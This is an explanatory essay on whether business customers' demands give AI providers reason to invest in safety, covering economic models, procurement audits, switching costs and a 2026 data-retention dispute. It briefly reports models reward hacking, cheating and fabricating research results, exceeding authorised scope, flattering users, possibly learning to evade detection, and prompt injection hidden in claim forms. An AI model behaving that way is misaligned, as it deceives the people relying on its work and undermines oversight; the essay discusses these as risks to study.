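Respectable companies can also give instructions that harm others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that employees can do their jobs very reliably while compromising safety, because most organisations exist for purposes other than safety. Similarly, an AI agent told to cut a factory's waste bill might reliably pick the cheapest disposal firm without asking where the waste ends up.

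Customers' experience is also a poor guide to rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a company that tries it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 tasks without a disaster, and those tasks would have to resemble its real work. Few buyers will pay for that much testing. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but they can require manufacturers to provide evidence that an ordinary customer could not collect. A provider sees far more use than any one buyer does, so it is better placed to find rare failures, but it may have little commercial reason to look for those that no customer has noticed.

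Careful tests can also mislead. In another part of their experiment, Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. They hoped this view would stop cheating from spreading into worse behaviour. The model seemed to accept it under questioning and in debate, but after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. A buyer who relied on the model's answers about itself would have expected it to misbehave less.

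Deception is the hardest case, because a deceived customer is often satisfied. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges instances of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as R&D World reported. A company that receives an invented result may pay for it, act on it and renew its contract. Customers may also be satisfied with an agent that exceeds its authorised scope to finish a job, or with a chatbot that flatters its user.

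Pressure from customers could make misconduct harder to find. If buyers object only to cheating they can see, a provider can satisfy them by training away the visible signs. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It credited OpenAI with not training the model on its written reasoning in ways that would encourage the model to hide its intentions. Customers would probably welcome future models that showed far fewer signs of misconduct, but METR said it might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

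## When does a buyer's demand make the seller invest in safety?

Economists who study product safety generally agree that markets give firms some reason to make safe products. Buyers who know how dangerous a product is will pay less for it or refuse it, so a firm can earn back at least part of what it spends on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this reasoning to AI firms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. In a well-functioning market where everyone is fully informed about the expected harm, companies should invest the socially optimal amount in safety, which means spending until another dollar of safety work would prevent less than a dollar of harm.

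The result also requires that none of the harm falls on people outside the sale. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as the people in the car.

### Which conditions fail for AI

Buyers know too little about AI systems to judge their safety. Askell and colleagues point out that airline passengers cannot judge the safety of aviation software, and expect buyers to have the same trouble with complex AI models. Buyers could wait to see which products cause accidents, but everyone would be exposed to the unsafe ones in the meantime.

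Sellers may not know enough about their models' safety either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. A seller that relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem, however much its customers were willing to pay for safety.

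Much of the harm also falls on outsiders. If a court buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer from its biases. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to a particular company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds harms that arrive late or are hard to trace to their source, and it classes all of these as market failures because firms have less incentive to prevent them.

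Competition can weaken the incentives that remain. If one provider cuts its testing to launch sooner, its rivals may do the same to keep up, and they could all end up in the same positions with riskier products. Askell and colleagues think drug companies avoid this race because regulation and liability make carelessness expensive for all of them. They concede that their argument depends on a real first-mover advantage, and that late entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 while OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which suggests that the advantage was real in at least one case.

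### Tsoy's model, step by step

These arguments show the direction of the incentives, but not how much a buyer's demand increases the seller's investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) derives this from a mathematical model in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. The provider pays nothing when this happens, so it invests in safety only because the agencies will pay higher fees for a safer model.

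Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety work to do, for example by collecting more training data.
2. It bargains with each firm separately over the fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety work of its own to add.
4. The firms compete for customers. A firm whose chatbot causes more accidents has higher costs and loses business to its rivals.

The table lists the model's symbols, and the last column gives their values for an example with 20 travel agencies that pay a flat subscription fee.

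| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of downstream firms | 20 |
| n | The provider's safety work, counting the model's starting level as 1 | The provider chooses |
| k | Safety work that each firm adds | Each firm chooses |
| ρ | How well the provider's work carries over to a firm's own task: n units are worth n^ρ | 0.5 |
| λ_p and λ | Cost of one unit of safety work to the provider and to a firm | 1 and 1 |
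| b | Avoidable accident cost per unit of output, at the starting level of safety | See bA |
| A | Profit a firm loses when its cost per unit of output rises by 1 | bA = 144 |
| β | How fast accident costs fall as safety work increases | 1 |
| φ | The provider's bargaining power, or its share of the gains from a deal | 0.5 |
| Mq* | A firm's total output: market size M times output per consumer q* | See B |
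| B | Profit a firm gives up when the fee rises by 1 | Mq* |

The easiest way to solve the model is backwards, starting with the firms. Each firm's safety level is its own work plus what the provider's work is worth to it, k + n^ρ. Its avoidable losses from accidents are bA divided by that level raised to the power β. With β = 1, doubling the level halves the losses. The firm keeps adding safety work until another unit would save it less than the unit costs. This gives it a target level:

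k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the provider's work already takes the firm to its target, the firm adds nothing. Otherwise it makes up the difference.

The provider knows that the firms will behave this way. Each unit of work it does saves every firm some work, and it collects part of the saving through the fee. As long as the firms still have something to add, its most profitable choice is:

n_s = (m·φ·(Mq*/B)·ρ·λ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

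The provider receives Mq*/B dollars for each dollar of profit that a firm gives up in fees. With subscription fees, B equals Mq*, so the provider receives the full dollar.

### The travel agencies

In the example, each agency's target is the square root of 144, or 12 units. The twelfth unit costs 1 and cuts the agency's losses by about 1.09, from 13.09 to 12. A thirteenth would cut them by only about 0.92, so the agency stops at 12.

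Assuming that using the model is profitable for everyone, the provider chooses n = (20 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 1)² = 25 units of work. This saves each agency 5 units of its own work, and each agency does the other 7 needed to reach 12. If the provider did 36 units, it would save each agency one more unit, or 20 in total. It would collect half of that, 10, but the extra work would cost it 11.

The agencies and the provider would do better together if the provider did much more. If the agencies keep following the same rule, the best level for the industry is n = 100, which is worth 10 to each agency. Each agency then adds only 2.

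| Provider's work (n) | Worth to each agency | Each agency adds | Provider spends | Agencies spend | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra work) | 1 | 11 | 0 | 220 | 220 |
| 25 (provider's choice) | 5 | 7 | 24 | 140 | 164 |
| 100 (best for the industry) | 10 | 2 | 99 | 40 | 139 |

The provider underinvests because it captures only part of the benefit. Raising its investment from 25 to 100 would cost it 75 and save the agencies 100, but it would collect only 50 of those savings. The agencies would keep the other 50, so they could cover the provider's loss of 25 and still gain 25. But each agency bargains alone, and none wants to pay for work that also helps its rivals.

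The agencies reach 12 units in every row. In this case, the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive but doesn't make the chatbots less safe. The public would lose nothing as long as the agencies can do the missing work themselves.

### What makes the provider do more

The formula for n_s does not contain b, the cost of accidents to the firms. Suppose accidents became four times as costly for the agencies, so that bA rose from 144 to 576. Their target would double to 24 units, but the provider would still choose 25, and each agency would have to add 19 units instead of 7. The provider's choice stays the same because it is paid for saving its customers work, and one unit of its own work still saves them the same amount.

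The provider would do more safety work if it had more customers or more bargaining power, or if the work were more expensive for customers to do themselves. With all the bargaining power (φ = 1), it would choose a level of 100, which is best for the industry.

The result changes if customers cannot do the safety work at all, perhaps because they lack the data or the staff. Tsoy gives a second formula for the case where the firms add nothing:

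n_b = (m·φ·(Mq*/B)·ρ·β·bA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

If the agencies can add nothing themselves, the formula gives about 80 units of work by the provider, worth about 9 to each agency. That is three times what the provider did before, but the agencies are less safe than when they could add work of their own. This formula does contain b, so if accidents became four times as costly, the provider would raise its work to about 202 units, worth about 14 to each agency. In the model, then, buyers' concern about accidents affects the seller most when they depend on the seller to prevent accidents.

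How the provider charges also matters. When firms pay by the token, as Anthropic's customers mostly do, a higher fee raises a firm's cost for each sale and puts it at a disadvantage against its rivals. The firm then loses more profit than the provider gains in fees, which leaves less for the two to share. If the agencies' services were partial substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), token fees would lead the provider to choose about 15 units instead of 25, and each agency to add about 8 instead of 7.

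### Two kinds of competition

Competition between the agencies makes them safer. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. Tsoy finds that firms therefore choose more safety than would maximise the industry's profits, which is good for travellers. With the same partial substitutes, the agencies would make the most money together at about 4.4 units each, but competition drives them to 12.

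Askell and colleagues reach a gloomier conclusion because they consider competition in which the first provider to launch wins. Tsoy's model has no launch dates, so no provider can get ahead by skipping tests. The two results are compatible, because rivalry encourages safety when accidents raise a firm's own costs and discourages it when safety work delays a release. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' views, expected firms to release models even when the firms privately thought very large harms were probable. This is a single opinion, but it describes a pressure that Tsoy's model leaves out.

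The main version of the model has only one provider. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that competition would lower fees without changing how much anyone invests, as long as customers found it hard to switch. This seems to assume that each provider keeps as many customers as before. If two providers split the 20 agencies equally, then under the formula each would do only 6.25 units of safety work, worth 2.5 to an agency, because it could charge only half as many customers for the same work.

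### Harm that the buyer does not pay for

So far the agencies have paid for all the damage their chatbots do. The paper does not calculate what happens when they pay for only part of it, but Tsoy's formula can be used to do so. Suppose each accident costs an agency a quarter of the harm it causes, and outsiders bear the rest. With β = 1, the target safety level is proportional to the square root of the cost to the firm, so the agency chooses 12 units of safety, half the 24 it would choose if it bore all the harm.

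At 12 units of safety spending, avoidable harm is 48 per agency, of which the agency bears 12 and outsiders bear 36. If each agency spent another 12, the harm would fall to 24. Society would benefit overall, but the agency would be worse off because its own losses would fall by only 6.

Outsiders still get some protection, because the accidents that hurt them also hurt the agency. The shortfall grows as the firm's share of the harm shrinks. If the firm bore 1% of the harm, it would do a tenth of the right amount of extra safety work, and if it bore none, it would do no extra work. A company whose model helps a swindler defraud strangers may be close to that last case, unless the law or bad publicity makes it bear some of the harm.

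In the model, which simplifies how courts and contracts work, making the firms pay more would raise their safety level. But if a regulator moved part of the existing cost from the firms to the provider, the provider would recover it through higher fees, and investment would stay the same.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers smaller, more frequent errors, whose rate falls smoothly as developers add training data. The square-root calculation therefore should not be applied to a biological attack. Askell and colleagues give a separate reason to expect too little investment in preventing catastrophes: a company cannot lose more than it has. If a provider worth $10 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the provider's own expected loss is at most $10 million. Even a court that made no mistakes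 could make the provider account for only 1% of the expected harm.

These results are theoretical, because Tsoy does not estimate φ, ρ or any other parameter from data. The model also assumes that the downstream firms are alike and that none can use AI to drive the others out of business. The travel agency numbers therefore illustrate the incentives without measuring the gap between what real providers spend on safety and what they should spend.

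### When a safety requirement backfires

A regulator might respond to such a gap by requiring downstream firms to meet a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below the level firms already choose has no effect and a higher one raises safety, although a very strict one could lead firms to stop using AI.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a requirement could reduce safety. In its model, a general provider supplies AI that a specialist firm adapts for a particular field. The two agree how to divide the revenue, then the provider invests in safety, and then the specialist adds more. Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and the cost of safety work rises with the square of the amount done.

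If the provider and the specialist split the revenue equally and face no regulation, the provider brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Each earns a profit of about 0.19. If a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already does, the provider can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must then reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. The specialist stays because it still makes a tiny profit, and the provider's profit rises to about 0.25. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

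The fall is small here, but Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version of their model, some weak requirement will backfire under any revenue split that gives both companies a share. They also find that well-chosen requirements on both companies can leave everyone better off. With minimum levels of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company gains from the other's safety work but can't count on it unless the regulator requires it.

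Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates the fee, so it earns less if it invests less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider has already secured its share and can cut back on investment without losing it.

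Private buyers could cause the same problem. Suppose a hospital requires a software firm's product to pass a safety test but sets no standard for the AI model it runs on. If the model provider's fee is already fixed, the provider can leave the safety work to the software firm. Setting a standard for the model as well would give the provider a reason to contribute.

### Quality that the buyer cannot see

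In Tsoy's model, downstream firms know how much safety work the provider has done when they negotiate. If they did not, the fee could not depend on that work. In the travel example, a provider that had spent 24 on safety would get the same fee as one that had spent nothing, so it would spend nothing. The agencies would expect this and add 11 units of safety each, still reaching a level of 12 but at a total cost of 220 instead of 164. If they could not do the work themselves, safety would stay at the starting level of 1.

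The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the market for second-hand cars in 1970. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, which is too little for the owners of good cars, so they stop selling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the argument to AI and concludes that the market under-rewards care that a company cannot demonstrate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but much of this remains undisclosed. The report discusses what policymakers can see, but an ordinary customer is unlikely to see more.

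A careful seller can convince customers of its care if it has proof that a careless seller would find too expensive to copy. Suppose care costs a seller $10 per customer, and customers would pay $15 more if they could recognise it. Suppose also that passing an audit costs a careful seller $3 per customer, while a careless one would have to spend $20 covering up its faults. The careful seller gains $2 per customer after paying for both the care and the audit. The careless one would lose $5 by passing, so customers can trust the result. If cheating the audit cost only $5, the careless seller would pass too and gain $10, and customers could no longer trust the result.

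Whether business buyers can tell careful providers from careless ones is an empirical question. But even an honest audit helps only with harm whose cost matters to the buyer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore concludes that disclosure is not enough when the harm to outsiders is large and hard to observe, and that liability rules must provide the missing incentive for safety.

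## What do business buyers check, and do they leave suppliers that fail?

Large companies now buy AI models much as they buy other software. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI. Their report, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, describes buyers who work through checklists, compare prices, and use public benchmark scores to narrow the field before running their own trials.

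### The purchase, step by step

Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to read home-insurance claims, check each one against the policy and approve small payments by itself.

The insurer's security team starts with a questionnaire about where the provider stores data, which staff and subcontractors can see it, and how quickly the provider reports a breach. Good answers suggest that a leak is less likely, which matters to the insurer and to the policyholders whose details are in the claims. But the provider fills in the form itself. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, told ITPro that he would address dependence on a few AI suppliers with his own monitoring and multiple suppliers, "not with questionnaires".

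Next, the insurer asks for evidence from outside auditors. A common document is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls, such as who can log in to its systems. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text the agent will read. A fraudster could put such instructions in a claim form.

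Many providers also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certified company must have a process for assessing how its systems could affect individuals and society. The auditor examines the management process but does not test how a model behaves. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company has a procedure for assessing dangerous models without judging whether any particular decision was right. Anthropic presents its certificate as independent validation of its risk frameworks.

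The lawyers then negotiate data terms, including who owns the model's answers and whether the provider may train on the insurer's documents. Some ask for zero data retention, in which the provider promises to discard prompts and answers after processing each request. This leaves the provider with less evidence when it looks for misuse. These terms protect confidential information, but the insurer can't learn from them how well the agent will judge a claim.

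An insurer can pilot an AI agent by running it on old claims whose correct outcomes it knows and counting the mistakes. This test can detect both overpayments and wrongly rejected claims, but the insurer has a stronger reason to look for overpayments, because it loses money on them and will want a better model. When the agent wrongly rejects a claim, the policyholder loses money, and the insurer may even gain unless the policyholder complains. The insurer has almost no reason to test whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

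The last step is the contract, which sets the price, divides responsibility for losses and can require notice before the provider changes the model. In ITPro's article, Charles Radclyffe, chief executive of the software company EA Global AI, advised buyers to secure the right to take their prompts, workflows and evaluations with them when they leave, as well as their data. The contract affects how easily the insurer can act on any harm it finds, but the insurer has to detect that harm by other means.

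| Step | Failures that hurt the customer | Harm to outsiders | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Can reveal weak data protection | Can reveal risks to personal data | Only if the buyer asks |
| SOC 2 report | Can reveal weak security controls | Mainly risks to personal data | Little, beyond general security |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Can reveal poor management | Shows whether a process exists | Shows whether a process exists |
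| Data terms | Reveal how the provider may use data | Reveal some privacy risks | None |
| Pilot test | Can reveal common errors | Only if the buyer looks for them | Almost none |
| Contract | Detects nothing, but divides losses | Detects nothing | Detects nothing |

Buyers who care about severe risks can find some information about them. Anthropic publishes test results with each new family of models and reports on the dangers of its systems every three to six months. An insurer could make such reports a condition of purchase. But the reports would not help the insurer predict how an AI agent will handle a claim for a burst pipe, and everyone else would share any wider benefit.

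### Certificates for AI agents

In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that is meant to cover what SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 leave out. Fortune (2025) reported that Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, invested in AIUC's first funding round, which raised $15 million. More than 60 corporate security leaders helped develop the standard, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm AIUC authorised to audit against it.

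The AIUC-1 process usually takes four to eight weeks. In *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), Sigman, who works for Schellman, explains that AIUC first compares a company's practices with the standard and helps it fix the gaps. AIUC then attacks the agent in simulations to see whether it invents facts, leaks data, uses tools without permission or produces harmful content. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. The voice-technology company ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 simulations, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

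The insurer would learn much more about an agent from these tests than from a SOC 2 report. The tests also cover some harm to outsiders, since an agent that resists prompt injection is harder for a criminal to use against other people. The standard is weaker on severe risks. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, one control is to "implement or document guardrails" against catastrophic misuse. Zeltser warns that companies can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone.

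Buyers' demands could also reach model providers through AIUC-1. ElevenLabs lists checks on "upstream providers" among AIUC-1's requirements, so a downstream firm that wants a certificate must examine the company whose model it uses. How much this adds depends on whether the firm tests the model or just collects the provider's existing certificates.

The company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate pays for it, as is usual with SOC 2 reports. It also chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a buyer may see a certificate for a different configuration from the one it plans to use. Zeltser is mainly concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this to how credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial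 crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed, because AIUC insures those agents. This gives AIUC a reason to test for losses that its policies cover, but a weaker reason to test for harm that nobody could claim for. AIUC's help before the test makes an agent safer if the company uses it to repair real faults. But if companies mostly learn what the tests cover, careless sellers can get the certificate more easily.

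### What buyers say they want

Wang and colleagues asked buyers in 2025 how they chose models and found that security and cost had grown in importance relative to accuracy and reliability. This was partly because buyers had come to trust the leading models. One executive said that for most tasks "all the models perform well enough now", so price had become much more important. A supplier therefore gains less from reliability once its rivals are also good enough. Some chief information officers also said they had bought ChatGPT for their companies because employees already loved it.

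EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (February 2026) gives better evidence that buyers worry about mistakes, because EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, has no stake in AI suppliers. The 347 insurers surveyed, from 25 countries, cited hallucinations, or inaccurate outputs, as the top risk of generative AI, followed by cybersecurity and data protection. Nearly two-thirds already used the technology, though most of those surveyed were still trying it out. About half had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023.

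The insurers were answering their own supervisor, so they had some reason to appear careful. They were also describing risks rather than choosing a supplier. The survey supports the claim that buyers want dependable systems, but it cannot show that they pay more for them.

Surveys that deal more directly with choosing a supplier show similar priorities. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026) covers 306 senior technology executives in 38 countries, who prioritised security, integration with existing systems and predictable prices. Verdantix, a research firm, offers its findings to AI companies as well as buyers. In Gartner's much smaller, undated poll, *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*, 70 people chose their top priority aside from cost. Performance and accuracy came first with 36%, followed by integration with 29% and privacy and security with 23%.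 The poll's answer options did not mention harm to people outside the company.

"Security" in these surveys probably refers mostly to the buyer's own data and systems. Protecting that data also helps outsiders when it is about them, but buyers' demand for this kind of security gives a provider much less reason to stop its model from helping someone attack a different company.

### What makes customers switch

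Customers' behaviour suggests that they change suppliers mainly to get more capable models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports an a16z survey of 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The sample was not random and may over-represent companies that were ahead in using AI. Anthropic had gained more ground since May 2025 than any other leading provider, and 44% of the companies used its models in production. Three-quarters of its customers used Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its most advanced models. Executives who used Claude for programming and data analysis said they had adopted it because it had improved rapidly.

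Many OpenAI customers stayed on older models because these still worked well enough. Capability seems to win new customers, while habit and the cost of switching help keep existing ones. The evidence of Anthropic's gains comes from a16z, which owns part of OpenAI, so it is unlikely to be biased in favor of a16z's own investment.

Trust also had some influence. In the same survey, 65% of companies preferred an established supplier's product when one was available, and their reasons included trust, integration and simpler purchasing. But a company may trust a supplier because they have worked together for 20 years, without knowing how carefully the supplier tests its AI.

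Most large customers do not depend on a single model. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of companies were using or testing models from at least three families in January 2026. Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. In the 2025 survey, the main reason for using several was that different models suited different tasks. Using several models makes a customer's threat to leave more credible, because it can move some of its work to a supplier it already knows, whether over a safety failure or a price rise.

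Many companies would still struggle without their main AI supplier. In Zapier's *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations*, only 6% of US executives said they could lose it overnight without interruption. Another 20% said they would lose efficiency, 27% said they relied on AI suppliers for most or all of their operations, and the remaining 47% said at least one key function would stop working properly. ITPro described that last result as more severe. Zapier gave the sample as 542 executives in its April 2026 press release.

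Executives also underestimated how hard it was to switch suppliers. Zapier found that 89% thought they could do it within four weeks. Two-thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms, and 58% of those said the attempt had failed or taken much more effort than expected.

The more it costs to switch suppliers, the more carelessness a customer will tolerate. Suppose switching to a rival would cost a company $3 million, and it expects to use the rival for three years. It will switch only if its current supplier's faults cost it more than $1 million a year. If it has already connected the rival's model to its systems and switching would cost only $300,000, the threshold falls to $100,000 a year. In both cases, only harm that costs the company itself money counts towards the threshold.

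An opinion article in Observer (2026) treats the difficulty of switching suppliers as a reward for good behaviour. In its account, a predictable model gets approval from legal and compliance teams, the company builds its work around the model, and trust then makes it hard to replace. But the same difficulty protects a supplier that becomes careless after winning its customers.

A shutdown in the summer of 2026 showed that some customers were more dependent on a single model than others. Karstens told ITPro that Anthropic was under orders to block foreign nationals from its top models and could only comply in time by switching them off for everyone. He said that teams prepared to lose any model "barely noticed", while others had to scramble. The same preparation would let a customer leave a careless supplier quickly instead of having to put up with more.

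### Microsoft and CrowdStrike

Business software has a longer history than AI of customers discovering that a supplier they depend on has been careless. In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's web server software. Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives immediately. Switching was practical because Apache, a rival web server, was free and already widely used.

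In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told employees in a memo to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. He warned that people would otherwise be unwilling or unable to use the rest of Microsoft's work. The company then stopped new development on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 engineers trained and reviewed old code. Gates later put the cost at more than $100 million.

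This precedent supports the argument better than Anthropic's history does, because Microsoft had put features first and changed after customers suffered. The work also helped outsiders, since infected computers had been attacking other people's machines. Gates's memo also mentioned the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the need to protect critical infrastructure, so customers were not the only influence.

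The change did not last, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts. In 2023 hackers linked to China got into email accounts at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. They used a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired. The board concluded in a 2024 report that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, that its security culture was inadequate and that it had moved away from the priorities in Gates's memo.

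One of the board's findings shows how a demand for reliability can weaken security. Microsoft used to replace these keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Customers notice an outage at once, but they could not see that an old key still worked. The State Department detected the intrusion with the help of detailed activity logs it had paid extra for.

Microsoft's customers did not visibly leave in large numbers. Its annual report lists revenue of about $282 billion for the year to June 2025, 15% more than the year before, although a total that large could hide some departures. Microsoft responded to the criticism in May 2024, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security above other priorities and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to security. The government's public rebuke is a more likely cause of these changes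 than lost sales.

CrowdStrike, a security company, publishes a more direct measure of whether customers leave. Its financial reports give a gross retention rate, the share of subscription revenue that remains after subtracting customers who left over the past year. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. Its retention rate was about 98% at the end of that month and 97% six months later. The rate was still 97% a year after the outage, so customers were not just waiting for their contracts to expire before leaving.

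Gross retention leaves out customers who stayed but spent less. After the outage, CrowdStrike offered customers extra products and flexible terms, and it expected these offers to reduce subscription revenue by about $30 million in each of the next two quarters. It also began to release updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. So customers got improvements without leaving, though lawsuits and bad publicity probably helped.

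### How AI differs

A company that uses an AI model for simple tasks can replace it more easily than it could replace an operating system. It may already have a contract with a rival supplier, and metered billing lets it reduce its use the same day. By contrast, CrowdStrike's customers had its software on every protected machine, and removing it would have left them exposed until they installed a replacement.

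Agents make AI products harder to switch, as the older software was. One executive told Wang and colleagues in 2025 that his company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models, and that changing models could now take a lot of engineering time. Karstens expects switching to get harder as customers keep documents and projects inside AI tools. The customers who give agents the most responsibility may therefore find it hardest to leave a careless supplier, even though they have the most to lose from its mistakes.

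AI failures may also be harder to notice than those of other software. When a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers in July 2024, customers noticed immediately and soon knew whom to blame. An insurer whose AI agent wrongly rejects one claim in a hundred might take months to notice, and might then blame its own instructions instead of the model.

Many large companies get AI through suppliers they already depend on. Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that Microsoft 365 Copilot was the leading workplace chat product among the companies they surveyed. Microsoft builds Copilot on other firms' models as well as its own. A customer unhappy with one of those firms' models would usually have to stop using Copilot or persuade Microsoft to replace the model before its provider lost any revenue.

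## What happened when business customers objected to a safety measure?

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a safety measure under which it would keep every prompt and answer from its most capable models for 30 days. For those models, this ended the zero data retention that many business customers had negotiated. Anthropic's *API and data retention* already allowed exceptions to zero retention to comply with the law or combat misuse. Customers objected to the new measure, a rival offered them better terms, and within three months Anthropic had announced a different design.

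### The 30-day rule

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block some requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned clients that Anthropic's new data retention rule for these models overrode their existing agreements with no opt-out, even if they bought the models through another company's cloud. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Businesses that didn't want their data stored could stay with Anthropic's less capable models.

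Anthropic's reason for retaining data was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists state-sponsored espionage and data extortion among its examples. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described the same problem in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could come from an ordinary engineer, and a system that discards the first before it receives the second cannot connect them.

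Customers benefit most from this kind of monitoring when somebody steals their credentials. A thief with a company's API key, the code that lets its software call the model, can send requests that look like the company's own. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said in a risk report published on 14 August that it had seen attackers use compromised accounts against the customers who owned them, and had caught several only by looking across many requests. Thieves can also use stolen keys to harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Earlier detection would have helped both the key's owner and the retailer.

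By default, none of Anthropic's staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one if, for example, an automated system had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to delete nearly all of it after 30 days, though it could keep flagged material for up to two years.

### Why customers objected

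Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its legal and compliance teams reviewed how Anthropic would handle data, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. The company feared that staff would enter customer details or other confidential information into the model. Microsoft is not a typical customer, since it sells its own AI tools and was already moving its developers from Claude Code to one of them.

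Other organisations had similar worries. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models' reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its private questions. It adds that many businesses declined to use the model. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), an anonymous consultant who works closely with Anthropic says many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. Neither source gives the number of companies that refused.

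Regulated firms had made promises to other people about their data. A bank that let Anthropic store customer information would have to add Anthropic to a list of trusted data vendors, tell its customers and update their contracts. It would also have to check Anthropic's storage against the bank's own rules for sensitive data. Other rules limit who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. The firms had cleared and trained their own staff to handle this material, but not Anthropic's reviewers.

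Stored data can also end up in court. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect its zero-retention customers because it had never kept their data. A law firm with zero retention could tell its clients that OpenAI had none of their data to hand over.

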